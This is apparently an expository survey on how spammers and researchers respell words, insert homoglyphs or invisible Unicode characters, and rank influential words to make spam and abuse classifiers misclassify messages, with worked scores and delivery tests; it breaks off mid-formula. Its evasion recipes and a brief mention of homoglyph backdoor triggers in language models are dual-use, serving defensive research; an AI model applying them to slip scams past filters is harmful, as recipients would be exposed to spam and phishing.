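# Character-level edits against spam and abuse classifiers: how they degrade detection and what augmentation with edited text gains

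## Spam and abuse filters and the respelling of words to evade them

Character-level edits are small changes to the spelling of a message, such as "fr3e" for "free" or "cl aim" for "claim". A person can still read the edited message, but an automatic filter may misclassify it. Spammers started using these respellings when email filters began to look for particular words, and researchers later found that neural networks misclassify respelled messages too. The most common remedy is to train the filter on edited copies of messages. How much this helps depends on how the filter classifies messages and how much the sender knows about it.

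### From message to score

A text classifier assigns a message to one of a few fixed classes, here "spam" or "legitimate", "abusive" or "acceptable". It computes a score and flags the message if the score exceeds a threshold. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described a filter for his own mailbox that is simple enough to follow by hand. The program cuts each message into tokens (words and word-like strings) and counts how often each token occurs in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones. From the counts it works out, for every token, the probability that a message containing it is spam: .97 for "sex" in Graham's mail, .99 for "sexy". When a new message arrives, the program takes the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lie furthest from a neutral .5 and combines them:

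P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

The filter flags the message if P exceeds .9. The two words above alone give P = .9997. A token missing from the table gets .4, because Graham thought spam words are mostly familiar. This default helps a newly respelled word get past the filter.

The closely related naive Bayes filter, which treats each word as independent evidence, reduces to a sum. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, wrote it as

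score(x) = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

where xᵢ are the words and other features of message x. Every word thus carries a weight, positive if it is commoner in spam and negative if it is commoner in legitimate mail. A sender who wants a lower score can either get rid of positive weight, which is the purpose of respelling, or add negative weight by padding the message with innocent words. Neural classifiers replace the sum with a far more complicated function of the text, but they too end in a score and a threshold.

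Spam is unsolicited bulk mail, usually advertising. Phishing messages impersonate a bank, an employer or an online service to obtain passwords or payment details, while scams use a false story or offer to obtain money. Harassment is abuse aimed at a person or group. These are different detection problems, and Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*, reviewed spam and hate speech as separate applications. Bulk advertising repeats the same sales vocabulary to thousands of recipients. A good phishing message copies the wording of a genuine notice, so its link and sender address are more useful for detection than its words. With harassment, the same word can be an insult in one exchange and a joke in another. Respelling should affect detection most where a few words determine the classifier's score, as in drug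 advertisements or slurs.

All of this concerns content-based filtering, which examines the message itself. Mail services also use blacklists of addresses and servers whose mail they refuse, whitelists of senders they accept, and reputation systems that rate a source by its past behaviour. Changing a letter in the body of a message affects none of these. The two kinds of filtering overlap somewhat, since Graham's filter also counted tokens in the message headers and so picked up server names and routes as well as words. Nelson pointed out that the trained classifier in the widely used SpamAssassin is only one of several components. A fall in a classifier's detection rate therefore does not produce an equal rise in the spam that reaches people's inboxes.

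### Counting the errors

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues published counts that show how the usual measures change under attack. They ran a naive Bayes filter on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, and simulated a spammer who knew the filter and could add up to 20 words to each message. The attack added words rather than respelling them, but the measures are calculated the same way for both.

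| Messages | Flagged as spam | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 481 spam, unaltered | 387 | 94 |
| The same 481, after the attack | 0 | 481 |
| 2,412 legitimate | 2 | 2,410 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of spam that the filter catches. It was 80.5% (387 of 481) before the attack and zero after it. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that the filter wrongly flags, which was less than 0.1% (2 of 2,412). Precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam, 387 of 389 before the attack. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified messages that the attack turns into errors. It was 100%, because all 387 caught messages escaped. If the attacker alters only spam that the filter would have caught, an attack with success rate A reduces a detection rate of D to D × (1 − A). An attack that succeeded half the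 time would have cut the detection rate from 80.5% to about 40%.

Accuracy, the share of all messages that the filter classifies correctly, can be badly misleading here. Over the whole collection it fell only from 96.7% to 83.3%, although the filter no longer caught any spam, because five in six messages were legitimate. On a test set that contains only spam, accuracy equals the detection rate. A filter that flagged every message would score 100% on such a test, so high accuracy there does not show how often the filter flags legitimate messages.

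False positives are usually the more harmful error. Graham judged that for most users, losing a legitimate email is an order of magnitude worse than receiving spam. Dalvi and colleagues penalized their filter 10, 100 or 1,000 times as heavily for a wrongly flagged message as for a missed one. As the penalty rose, misses on unaltered mail rose from 94 to 124 to 165, while false positives fell from two to one. Comparisons between filters therefore need a common false positive rate. Lowd and Meek fixed theirs at 10%, which seems excessive, though they attributed part of it to users mislabelling messages. At 5% their filters were more vulnerable to attack, as one would expect, because a filter that requires stronger evidence of spam leaves spammers with less evidence to hide.

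Precision also depends on how common the bad messages are. Suppose a filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. If half of all messages are spam, about 99% of the flagged messages will be spam, but if one comment in a hundred is harassment, fewer than half of the flagged comments will be harassment.

### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

The general name for an input that someone has altered to make a classifier err is an adversarial example. For character edits the definition runs as follows. Let C(x) be the classifier's verdict on message x, and let d(x, x′) be the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character substitutions, insertions and deletions that turns x into x′. Given a spam message x with C(x) = spam, an adversarial example is a message x′ such that

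- d(x, x′) ≤ k for some fixed budget k,
- x′ has the same meaning as x to a human reader, and
- C(x′) = legitimate.

Both "fr3e" and "cl aim" are at edit distance 1 from the original word. Swapping two neighbouring letters counts as 2 because it takes two of the basic operations.

The edit budget is meant to keep the text readable, but it does so only roughly. "V-i-a-g-r-a" is five insertions away from the plain word and is still easy to read, whereas a single substitution turns "now" into "not" and can change the meaning of a sentence. Researchers therefore add other restrictions or test the edited text on people. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018) attacked a neural classifier that sorts news items by topic, with a budget of 10% of the characters in each item. They barred any edit that produced another word in the vocabulary, then asked crowd workers to classify both clean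 and edited items. The workers' median accuracy fell from 87.49% on the clean items to 85.71% on the edited ones, all of which had fooled the classifier. This is good evidence that readers can still identify a news story's topic after such edits, but it doesn't show whether an edited sales pitch stays persuasive, which also matters to a spammer.

A white-box attacker knows the classifier's internals, including its weights, and can calculate which change would raise its error most. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, either a verdict alone or a score, and has to experiment. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the same division in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The black-box setting naturally fits spammers, who can open an account with the target mail service and see which test messages arrive. Lowd and Meek also considered a weaker "passive" attacker, who gets no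 feedback and relies on educated guesses.

These attackers all edit the words that they think, or have found, most affect the classifier's score, whereas random typos fall mostly on words that hardly affect it. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared their white-box attack with one that tried random character changes, and found the white-box attack much more damaging. Its stronger version made the classifier give wrong labels with 90% confidence on more than nine items in ten. To cause an error at 50% confidence, it had to change an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about eight in a 200-character text. A classifier that copes with ordinary typos may therefore still fail against deliberate edits.

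Evasion means altering a message so that a trained classifier misclassifies it. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (Kumar and Mehta, 2017) distinguished it from poisoning, in which the attacker plants messages in the training data. Evasion lets spam through, whereas poisoning can make a filter flag legitimate mail. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) described two tests in which common words poisoned a spam filter in this way, lowering its precision from 84% to 67% in one and from 94% to 84% in the other. Respelled words are normally used for evasion, but messages that contain them also enter the training data once users report them as spam.

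### From "V1agra" to neural classifiers

Early email filters looked for keywords, on the theory that words such as "Viagra" and "unsubscribe" occurred only in spam. Spammers quickly answered with "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe", as MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) recounted, and statistical filters of Graham's type came in partly as a response. Graham expected them to cope, because a filter that counts tokens will in time count the misspelled ones too. A year on, Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, had figures from his own mailbox: "Viagra" now carried a spam probability of .9848, and "V1agra" one of .9998. (The gap was unusually wide, he noted, because much of his legitimate mail was about spam and used the correct spelling.)

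When the other words in a message balance out, this one token decides the score. With the correct spelling, P is .9848 and the filter flags the message. With a spelling the filter has never seen, P is .4 and the message passes. Once the filter has counted that spelling in enough spam, P rises above .99, and the misspelling becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. Whether the trick keeps working depends on how quickly spammers can invent new spellings. Graham thought the odds were against them, since a spammer would have to be the first to use nearly every misspelling in the message. But Lee and Ng (2005), in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, collected forms such as "r.efina.nce", "mo>rtglage" and "v1@gra" from real spam and argued that no standard learning algorithm would see all the variants in a reasonable time. Sharma and Lewis of the filtering company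 Proofpoint, in *Exploiting spammers' tactics of obfuscations for better corporate level spam filtering*, described the same problem as a lag between the appearance of a spelling and the filter's next update. Graham's argument holds for spellings that many spammers share, but it is weaker where software can generate a new one for each message.

Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, grouped spammers' tricks by whether they break up words, disguise content (for example, by substituting letters) or try to shift the message's word statistics. They tested the last kind by adding words to one short spam message. Of 1,000 versions with 100 common English words added, the filter SpamBayes passed 943 as legitimate and the filter CRM114 passed none.

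The formal theory dates from the same year, 2004. Dalvi and colleagues treated filtering as a game in which the spammer looks for the cheapest change that gets a message through,

minimise W(x, x′) subject to C(x′) = legitimate,

where W is the cost of turning x into x′, and makes the change only if it costs less than the delivered message is worth. The edit budget k in the definition above is a simplified version of that limit. They then built a filter that anticipates this strategy. It asks of each innocent-looking message how probable it is that a spammer started from something worse. Against the word-adding attack it missed 93 of the 481 spam messages, where the ordinary filter had missed all of them, and it flagged no legitimate mail. The result rests on a strong assumption, namely that each side knows the other's costs and methods. When the authors let the game run for many rounds,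 it never settled in one of their scenarios: words that spammers overused lost their innocent weight, spammers dropped them, and the words became useful again.

Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked what an attacker could learn by sending queries. Their companion study of "good words", presented in 2005, measured such attacks on filters trained on 500,000 messages from Hotmail users. A passive attacker needed to add 112 words to get half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter, and 149 for a maximum entropy filter, which learns its weights jointly and was more accurate on clean mail. With tens of thousands of test queries, an attacker needed only 29 words for naive Bayes and 9 for maximum entropy. The maximum entropy filter was easier to fool with queries because it gave some words very large weights.

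Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, which was retraining. They added spam modified by the attacks, with its correct label, to the training data, and the retrained filters blocked almost exactly as much spam as before the attack, or slightly more. This is an early case of what researchers now call augmentation. Lowd and Meek tested the retrained filters against the same kinds of attack that had supplied the new training messages, a weakness that recurs in later work.

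None of these early attack experiments measured how respelling affects detection. Dalvi and colleagues added words or replaced them with synonyms, and Lowd and Meek left word obfuscation for future work. Character edits became a central research topic around 2017. By then, neural networks were commonly used to classify text, and image research had shown that tiny changes to a picture could make such networks misclassify a school bus as an ostrich. That year, researchers tested misspelled insults on Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer. *HotFlip*, which Lowd co-wrote, followed in 2018. One of its examples changes a single letter in a report about the Soweto township, so that "mood" reads "mooP". The edit changed the classifier's label from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

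## The edits and what they do to a classifier's input

Before a filter scores a message, it splits the text into units it can count or look up, such as words, pieces of words, characters or bytes. Character edits change these units. Changing "mood" to "mooP" alters one letter, but a program that looks up whole words loses a familiar word and gets a meaningless one instead. The size of the loss depends on the type of edit and the units the filter uses.

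### The edits on one word

Most published attacks use some selection of the edits below, applied here to the word "free".

| Edit | Result | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution, random letter | fqee | 1 |
| Substitution, neighbouring key | frwe | 1 |
| Substitution, look-alike | fr3e | 1 |
| Substitution, homoglyph | free, with a Cyrillic letter in third place | 1 |
| Insertion, letter | frxee | 1 |
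| Insertion, space | fr ee | 1 |
| Insertion, invisible character | free, with a zero-width space after the "r" | 1 |
| Deletion | fre | 1 |
| Swap of two neighbours | fere | 2 |

Keyboard substitutions imitate typing slips, while look-alike substitutions use characters with similar shapes, such as "3" for "e", "0" for "o" and "@" for "a". Homoglyphs are the extreme case, since the two characters look alike in most fonts and differ only in their underlying code.

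According to Alsmadi and colleagues, HotFlip replaces, inserts and deletes characters, and the black-box attacks DeepWordBug and TextBugger also swap neighbouring ones. Researchers usually add rules to keep the words legible. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested spam filters for text messages and edited only words from a list of the 500 most frequent spam keywords, with at most one changed character per keyword. They never deleted a word's first letter and never swapped its first or last, which leaves "free" with only one possible swap, "fere". They also left web addresses, email addresses and phone numbers alone, as a real sender presumably would, because a scam with a broken link earns nothing.

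Substitution, insertion, deletion and swapping are also the main kinds of typing error in English. *Stumbling Blocks* (2024), a test of detectors for machine-written text, took its list of typos from Kukich's 1992 work on spelling errors, and the list consists of these four. The paper also adds homoglyphs and invisible formatting characters, which people don't type by accident. A filter can't treat every misspelling as a sign of an attack, because honest senders produce many of the same misspellings as attackers.

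*From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020) presents a wider catalogue, Zéroe, with ten ways of respelling the sentence "Adversarial attacks are harmless." Most repeat the basic edits. One deletes the vowels, which gives "dvrsrl ttcks r hrmlss". The "intruder" attack inserts the same symbol several times in a word, as in "h}ar}m}less", and the "segment" attack deletes the space between two words, as in "attacksare". Another shuffles a word's inner letters, turning "harmless" into "hmarsels". Others replace letters with similar-looking ones from across the world's scripts, or copy real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history.

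The phonetic attack is meant to change a word's spelling but keep its sound, as in "attaks". Eger and Benz generated these spellings with one model that turns letters into sounds and another that turns the sounds back into letters. Many words came out unchanged, which made this the weakest of the ten attacks. Its low impact is therefore poor evidence that classifiers can handle phonetic spelling. *BERT-Defense* (2021), which reused the catalogue, also found the phonetic edits too weak and modified them.

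### Counting the neighbours of "free"

Using only the 26 lower-case letters, a single substitution, insertion or deletion can turn "free" into 229 different strings, all at edit distance 1. Replacing one of the four letters with any of 25 others gives 100 strings. A letter can be inserted in any of five places, which makes 130 insertions but only 126 distinct strings, because some coincide. For example, adding an "r" before or after the existing one gives "frree" either way. Deleting a letter gives three strings ("ree", "fee" and "fre"), because removing either "e" has the same result. Swapping adjacent letters adds "rfee" and "fere".

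For a word of n letters and an alphabet of a characters, the general counts are

- n(a − 1) substitutions,
- (n + 1)(a − 1) + 1 insertions, and
- at most n deletions.

A few of the 229 strings are real words, such as "tree", "flee", "freed" and "fee". Ebrahimi and colleagues barred edits that produce real words in *HotFlip*. Nearly all the other strings will appear rarely or never in the ordinary mail used to train a filter.

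The number of possible versions multiplies when a sender edits several words. "Claim" and "prize" each have five different letters and therefore 281 neighbours. A sender who makes one edit in each of "claim", "free" and "prize" can choose between 229 × 281 × 281 versions, or about 18 million, using only lower-case letters. Developers can't collect that many versions one by one, so a filter would have to learn what edited words have in common.

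Unicode, the standard that covers nearly all writing systems, makes the alphabet far larger. It had 143,859 characters in 2021, which gives "free" about 1.3 million neighbours at edit distance 1. Only a small fraction of these are readable, but some of those look exactly like the original.

### Edits that do not show on the screen

Unicode gives every character a number, its code point, and a font supplies the shape that appears on the screen. Two characters can share a shape, and some have none. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) used this mismatch between code points and shapes to build a systematic attack on language software. Salman and colleagues took their invisible edits from the paper's published code. The paper's title contains 1,000 characters that do not display. Boucher and colleagues described four types of imperceptible edit, which they defined as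 an edit that either leaves the displayed text unchanged in software that follows the Unicode standard or changes it too slightly for an average reader to notice in a common font.

Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space (code point U+200B), take up no room on the line. *Fall of Giants* (2021) identified 24 such characters that an attacker can use. Inserting one of them into any one of the three gaps between the letters of "free" gives 72 strings that look identical to the original word, and allowing up to one in each gap gives 15,624.

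Homoglyphs are visible characters with the same or nearly the same shape, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" (U+0430). The Unicode Consortium publishes two lists of them, one of characters that fonts are meant to draw identically and one of characters that people tend to confuse, according to *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024). Some homoglyphs are on an ordinary keyboard. In many fonts a capital "I" looks like a small "l", and in July 2000 scammers collected PayPal passwords using the address "paypaI.com", with a capital "I" in place of the final "l".

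Reordering edits use Unicode control characters that change the direction in which text is displayed. Unicode includes these characters so that writers can mix English with Hebrew and Arabic, which run from right to left. One of them is the right-to-left override (U+202E). If a sender stores this character followed by "eerf", the screen shows "free". Boucher and colleagues did the same with a payment instruction. The reader sees "account 1234", but the stored digits are 4321, and a translation program gave the account number as 4321 in its French version.

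Deletion edits use the backspace character (U+0008). Where the display software applies it, the stored text "frx", backspace, "ee" appears as "free". The name is slightly confusing because the sender adds two characters to the text, the "x" and the backspace, and the deletion happens only on display.

Such edits can make a program process different text from what people read. When Boucher and colleagues replaced a Latin "a" in "paypal" with its Cyrillic lookalike, Google Translate rendered the word in Russian as "папа" ("father") instead of "PayPal". A Google search for "The meaning of life" normally returned about 990 million results, but it returned none after they added 250 invisible characters to the query.

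Spammers found these tricks before researchers did. In 2018 SpamAssassin's developers discussed how to handle zero-width characters that had turned up in sextortion scams, which threaten to publish intimate material unless the victim pays. Late that year, according to *Fall of Giants*, the security company Avanan found phishing emails that had got past Microsoft's Office 365 filters with zero-width characters inside their web addresses. Browsers now give some protection against homoglyphs in web addresses, but not in the text of a message. They display suspicious addresses in a plain-letter code, so "paypal.com" with two Cyrillic letters appears as a string starting with "xn--".

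### From the edited word to the model's input

The next table shows how different classifiers would represent some of these edits. The word pieces come from a small made-up vocabulary that contains "free", "fee", "claim", "aim", "prize", "fr", "ee", "cl", and each Latin letter and digit. The bytes are in UTF-8, the most common encoding for Unicode text, and are written in hexadecimal.

| Text | Whole words | Word pieces | Bytes |
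|---|---|---|---|
| free | free | free | 66 72 65 65 |
| fr3e | unknown | fr, 3, e | 66 72 33 65 |
| fere | unknown | f, e, r, e | 66 65 72 65 |
| fee | fee | fee | 66 65 65 |
| fr ee | unknown, unknown | fr, ee | 66 72 20 65 65 |
| free, Cyrillic third letter | unknown | unknown | 66 72 D0 B5 65 |
| free, zero-width space after "r" | unknown | unknown | 66 72 E2 80 8B 65 65 |

Filters that count words, such as Graham's or naive Bayes, lose the most. The filter looks up "fr3e" in its word list, finds no entry, and so misses the evidence that "free" would have supplied. Changing one letter therefore does as much damage as replacing the whole word. Every edit in the table of edits has this effect except "fee", which is in the word list but has its own weight, unrelated to free offers.

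Neural classifiers with a fixed vocabulary replace each word with a learned vector, a list of numbers. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) describes this as the usual arrangement in systems built on recurrent neural networks, which process a text word by word. All words outside the vocabulary share one entry, "unknown", so the classifier cannot distinguish "fr3e", "pr1ze" and a rare surname. If the spam in the training data contained many misspellings, the model can learn to associate "unknown" with spam, which makes it more likely to flag legitimate messages that contain unusual names. *Hidden Backdoors* uses the shared entry for a different kind of attack, in which someone plants homoglyphs in the training texts so that the resulting unknown tokens later work as a secret trigger.

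Most newer models avoid the problem of unknown words by splitting them. BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models that researchers often adapt for classification, split words into subwords. Jezabek and Singh (2022) explain in *MockingBERT* that BERT's tokeniser, WordPiece, usually keeps a common word whole and splits a rare or invented one into pieces. In their example, "My hovercraft" becomes five tokens. WordPiece takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of a word, then repeats this with the remainder. With the invented vocabulary above, "fr3e" becomes "fr", "3" and "e".

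So the model still gets some input for the edited word, but the pieces carry associations from other texts in which they occurred. For example, the space in "cl aim" replaces a word typical of prize scams with a fragment and an everyday word, "aim". Jezabek and Singh point out that WordPiece and similar tokenisers first split text at its spaces, which likely makes them vulnerable to added or removed spaces. Removing a space seems to do less harm than adding one, though. The tokeniser can split "freeprize" back into "free" and "prize", which Eger and Benz gave as the reason joined words had little effect on RoBERTa.

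Eger and Benz found that inserted symbols and look-alike letters did the most damage. They attributed this partly to a high out-of-vocabulary rate and partly to the number of tokens, since RoBERTa splits a word wherever an unfamiliar character appears. RoBERTa accepts a limited number of tokens, so a heavily edited text may lose its ending. That could matter for a long email but hardly for a text message. RoBERTa builds its pieces from bytes and can represent any string, so "out of vocabulary" presumably means here that the pieces were rare in training. BERT's vocabulary contains only certain characters, so an unfamiliar homoglyph can make the whole word unknown. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on automatic fact-checking, lists both outcomes for homoglyphs and invisible characters: the word becomes "unknown" or is split into the wrong pieces. Some programs remove invisible characters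 before they split the text, so inserting them has no effect.

Models such as BERT also combine each token with the tokens around it. In "claim your fr3e prize now", the neighbouring words may make up for part of what the edit removed. This gives such models an advantage over word counts when the sender edits one word, but the advantage shrinks as the sender edits the neighbours too.

A filter can instead count short runs of characters, called n-grams. If "_" marks the edge of a word, "free" contains the three-character runs "_fr", "fre", "ree" and "ee_". In "fr3e" only "_fr" is left. Longer words keep more of their runs. The word "unsubscribe" has eleven, and one substitution in the middle destroys three. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), on disguising who wrote a text, reports that n-gram methods are robust to deliberate misspellings and whole-word methods are not. From these counts, the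 protection seems weakest for short words, and many of the words that spammers like to disguise are short.

Character and byte models process the whole string one symbol at a time, so an edit leaves most of their input unchanged. As the table shows, substituting a digit changes one byte of "free", the Cyrillic letter replaces one byte with two, and the zero-width space adds three. Some researchers therefore propose such models as a defence, although edits can still make these models misclassify text. Ebrahimi and colleagues, for example, used *HotFlip* to fool a character-level classifier.

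One reason for this weakness is that a character model has no built-in information about what letters look like. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) extended ELMo, a language model that builds its word vectors from characters, to cover 30,000 Unicode characters. After training it on a billion words, they checked which characters had the most similar vectors. The closest matches for "e", "i" and "A" were mostly Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters that look nothing like them. The model had learned almost none of the similarities that are obvious to a person, such as that between "ê" and "e", presumably because most of the characters rarely appeared in its training text.

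### A filter with four words

A small linear classifier makes the effect on the score easy to follow. Suppose it gives "free" a weight of 2.0, "prize" 1.5, "claim" 1.0 and "now" 0.1, and adds a constant, or bias, of −2.4 to every message. It converts the score s into a spam probability with the logistic function,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The message "Claim free prize now" scores 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 + 0.1 − 2.4 = 2.2. The results below assume that an edited word drops out of the sum.

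| Message | Score | Spam probability |
|---|---|---|
| Claim free prize now | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| Claim free prize n0w | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| Claim fr3e prize now | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Claim fr3e pr1ze now | −1.3 | 0.21 |

Editing "now" changes almost nothing, whereas editing "free" removes most of the evidence. All three respelled words are at edit distance 1 from the original, so the number of edits is a poor guide to the damage unless one also knows which words were edited. Attackers therefore search for the words that matter most. Zéroe picks its words at random, and Eger and Benz accordingly found that the damage grew roughly in line with the amount of text they changed.

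The number of edits needed to evade a filter also depends on its threshold. A filter that flags everything above 0.5 catches the message with one edit in "free" and misses it after the second. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.9 to flag less legitimate mail, the original message scores just above it, at 0.9002, and even the single edit "n0w" gets the message through.

Changing the model slightly shows how the other types of input behave. Suppose a subword filter splits "cl aim" into "cl", with a weight of zero, and "aim", with a weight of −0.2 because the word is more common in ordinary mail. The score then falls to 1.0 and the probability to 0.73, compared with 0.77 if "claim" had disappeared from the input. If the filter's training data included enough spam with "fr3e" to give it a weight of 3.0, that edit raises the probability to 0.96, just as "V1agra" became stronger evidence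 of spam than "Viagra" in Graham's mailbox.

Or suppose the filter has learned to give every unknown word a weight of 0.8. The message with two edits then scores 0.3 instead of −1.3, which gives a spam probability of 0.57, so the filter catches it again. But this weight also increases false positives. A harmless message consisting of four unfamiliar names would score 4 × 0.8 − 2.4 = 0.8, which gives a spam probability of 0.69.

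The example describes fairly well what happens in a word-counting filter. Neural classifiers, however, do not add up independent weights like this, so one can't work out the effect of an edit in advance.

### How well people read edited text

An edit is useful to the sender only if recipients can still read the message. What psychologists know partly supports and partly contradicts the claim that people easily read words whose letters are jumbled. A widely circulated internet text attributed this claim to research at Cambridge University, but no such research existed. A scientist at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, which studies how the brain processes language, had never heard of it and wrote a page on the evidence.

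Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tested the claim in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* by tracking the eye movements of thirty students as they read 80 sentences. The altered sentences had two neighbouring letters swapped in about 40% of their words, all of them content words of more than four letters.

| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 |
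| Inside the word | probelm | 227 |
| End of the word | problme | 189 |
| Beginning of the word | rpoblem | 163 |

Swaps inside a word slowed reading by 11%, and swaps at the beginning slowed it by 36%. The students answered comprehension questions accurately, although half of them said they had not understood a few words. Xiong, Qiao and Legge (2019) found the same order of difficulty with 18 people who read sentences aloud as the words flashed up one after another. These experiments give good support, at least for swaps, to the rule that attackers should leave the first and last letters alone.

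Substitutions are much harder to read. Rayner and colleagues summarize a 1975 experiment by Rayner and Kaiser in which similar-looking letters inside a word ("pncblem" for "problem") doubled the reading time, and dissimilar ones ("prkylem") tripled it. Dissimilar letters at the beginning ("fyoblem") quadrupled it. Comprehension suffered in every case except with similar letters inside the word. This gives spammers a reason to prefer "fr3e" to "fqee", even though both are equally unknown to many filters. However, all these figures come from texts with a large share of altered words, and a spam message with two or three edited keywords should be much easier to read.

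The best evidence on how well people read look-alike characters is an experiment by Eger and colleagues. They asked six university staff members and students to type out the original of sentences in which a program had replaced each character with a fixed probability, from 20% to 80%. The program chose replacements by comparing pictures of the characters pixel by pixel, by using their official Unicode names (so that "a" could become any character described as a small letter "a" with some addition), or, in the easiest condition, by putting one fixed accent on each letter, as in "přôfêssoř". Even at 80%, the participants got at least 93% of the characters right on average in every condition. They restored 75% of the accented sentences perfectly, compared with 72.5% of the unaltered ones. People make copying mistakes even with normal text, typically misspellings or the wrong type of quotation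 mark.

Replacements chosen by pixel similarity were the hardest to read. They sometimes turned one letter into another, such as "h" into "b", and they also changed digits, which a reader can't guess from the context. A spammer who needs people to call a number or pay a stated amount has good reason to leave the digits alone. The experiment measured how accurately the six participants could read the text when they were trying to decipher it, and someone glancing at an unwanted message will make less effort.

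Eger and Benz relied on these two studies when they chose edits that people can supposedly read, and their paper reports no reading test. Rayner and colleagues swapped one pair of neighbouring letters per word, whereas Zéroe's inner shuffle rearranges everything between the first letter and the last, so that "Adversarial" becomes "Aadrreavsil". We can infer little about the readability of such words from an 11% loss of reading speed for "probelm". Zéroe's visual edits come from a new model of what characters look like and differ from the edits that the six participants saw. For missing vowels, Eger and Benz cited earlier work that presumes readers need little effort. They included the full shuffle ("idaAasvrler") only for completeness and didn't expect people to read it well. Low scores on Zéroe's harsher settings may therefore be partly due to text that many people couldn't read either.

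Invisible characters and good homoglyphs do not make a message harder to read, because it looks the same as the original on the screen. Their success depends on whether the characters reach the recipient's device and display as intended.

### Whether the edited characters arrive

Messaging apps and phone networks process a text before it arrives, and any of them might remove or replace an unusual character. In most laboratory tests, researchers pass the edited string straight to the classifier, so they don't account for these changes. Salman and colleagues checked for them on real phones before testing any filters. They sent messages from a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra to another Samsung phone and to an iPhone 15 Pro Max, using both ordinary SMS and RCS, the newer standard that carries messages over the internet. For each type of edit, they sent ten messages per device and per standard, then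 inspected every one by hand.

Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact on both phones and over both standards, and displayed correctly. Reordering edits failed because the messaging app corrupted the control character while the sender was composing the message. The researchers therefore excluded reordering from the threats they considered realistic. They did not test the backspace edits.

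Ten messages can show that delivery is possible, but not that it is reliable. Even if all ten arrive, the true loss rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, though that would hardly hinder a spammer who sends thousands of messages. The failure of the reordering edits is less conclusive, because it happened in the app on one sending phone. Bulk senders often use a programming interface instead, and the test does not show whether the control character would survive that route or email.

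## How attackers choose which characters to edit

The four-word filter shows why placement matters. "Claim free prize now" scores 2.2, and with a threshold of 0.5 on the spam probability it passes only if the score drops below zero. No single edit achieves that. A sender who edits two words can choose between six pairs:

| Edited words | Score | Spam probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| free, prize | −1.3 | 0.21 | passes |
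| free, claim | −0.8 | 0.31 | passes |
| prize, claim | −0.3 | 0.43 | passes |
| free, now | 0.1 | 0.52 | flagged |
| prize, now | 0.6 | 0.65 | flagged |
| claim, now | 1.1 | 0.75 | flagged |

Editing two words at random works half the time, for three of the six possible pairs, whereas editing the two words with the largest weights always works. Random choice does much worse in a longer message. If the message also contains sixteen words of zero weight, only three of the 190 possible pairs, or 1.6%, get it past the classifier. The attacker therefore has to find the words with large weights, and the published methods differ mainly in how much knowledge of the classifier they require.

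### Edits without access to the classifier

Random editing needs only the message and no queries to the classifier, but it rarely works. In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) randomly edited 10% of the words in film reviews and fooled three sentiment classifiers in only 0.8% to 2.7% of cases. Their white-box attack changed about the same share of words or less and succeeded in 80% to 95% of cases.

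A sender can also choose words without querying the classifier by using a fixed list of spam keywords, such as the 500 that Salman and colleagues used. The sender respells any listed words in the message, within limits that keep them readable. However, the list may include words that are frequent in spam but have little effect on the classifier's decision, such as "now" in the example.

Sabir, Babar and Gaire, in *ReinforceBug*, built a better list by measuring the words' effect on a classifier. For each frequent word w, they took the k messages E₁…Eₖ that contain it and averaged the relative change in the score F when they deleted it:

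I(w) = (1/k) Σᵢ |F(Eᵢ) − F(Eᵢ without w)| / F(Eᵢ)

In emails, the influential words included "click" and "deal", but also "attached" and "thanks", which few people would list as spam vocabulary. Compiling a list of influential words takes many queries, but the attacker can then reuse it for new messages.

### Scoring the words

If the classifier returns a score, the attacker can measure the importance of each word in the message at hand. DeepWordBug, which Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) presented in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, offers four ways to do this. For a message of words x₁…xₙ and a classifier score F for the current class, they are

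- replace-one: R(xᵢ) = F(x₁…xₙ) − F(x₁…xᵢ₋₁, unknown, xᵢ₊₁…xₙ)
- temporal head: H(xᵢ) = F(x₁…xᵢ) − F(x₁…xᵢ₋₁)
- temporal tail: T(xᵢ) = F(xᵢ…xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁…xₙ)
- combined: C(xᵢ) = H(xᵢ) + λT(xᵢ)

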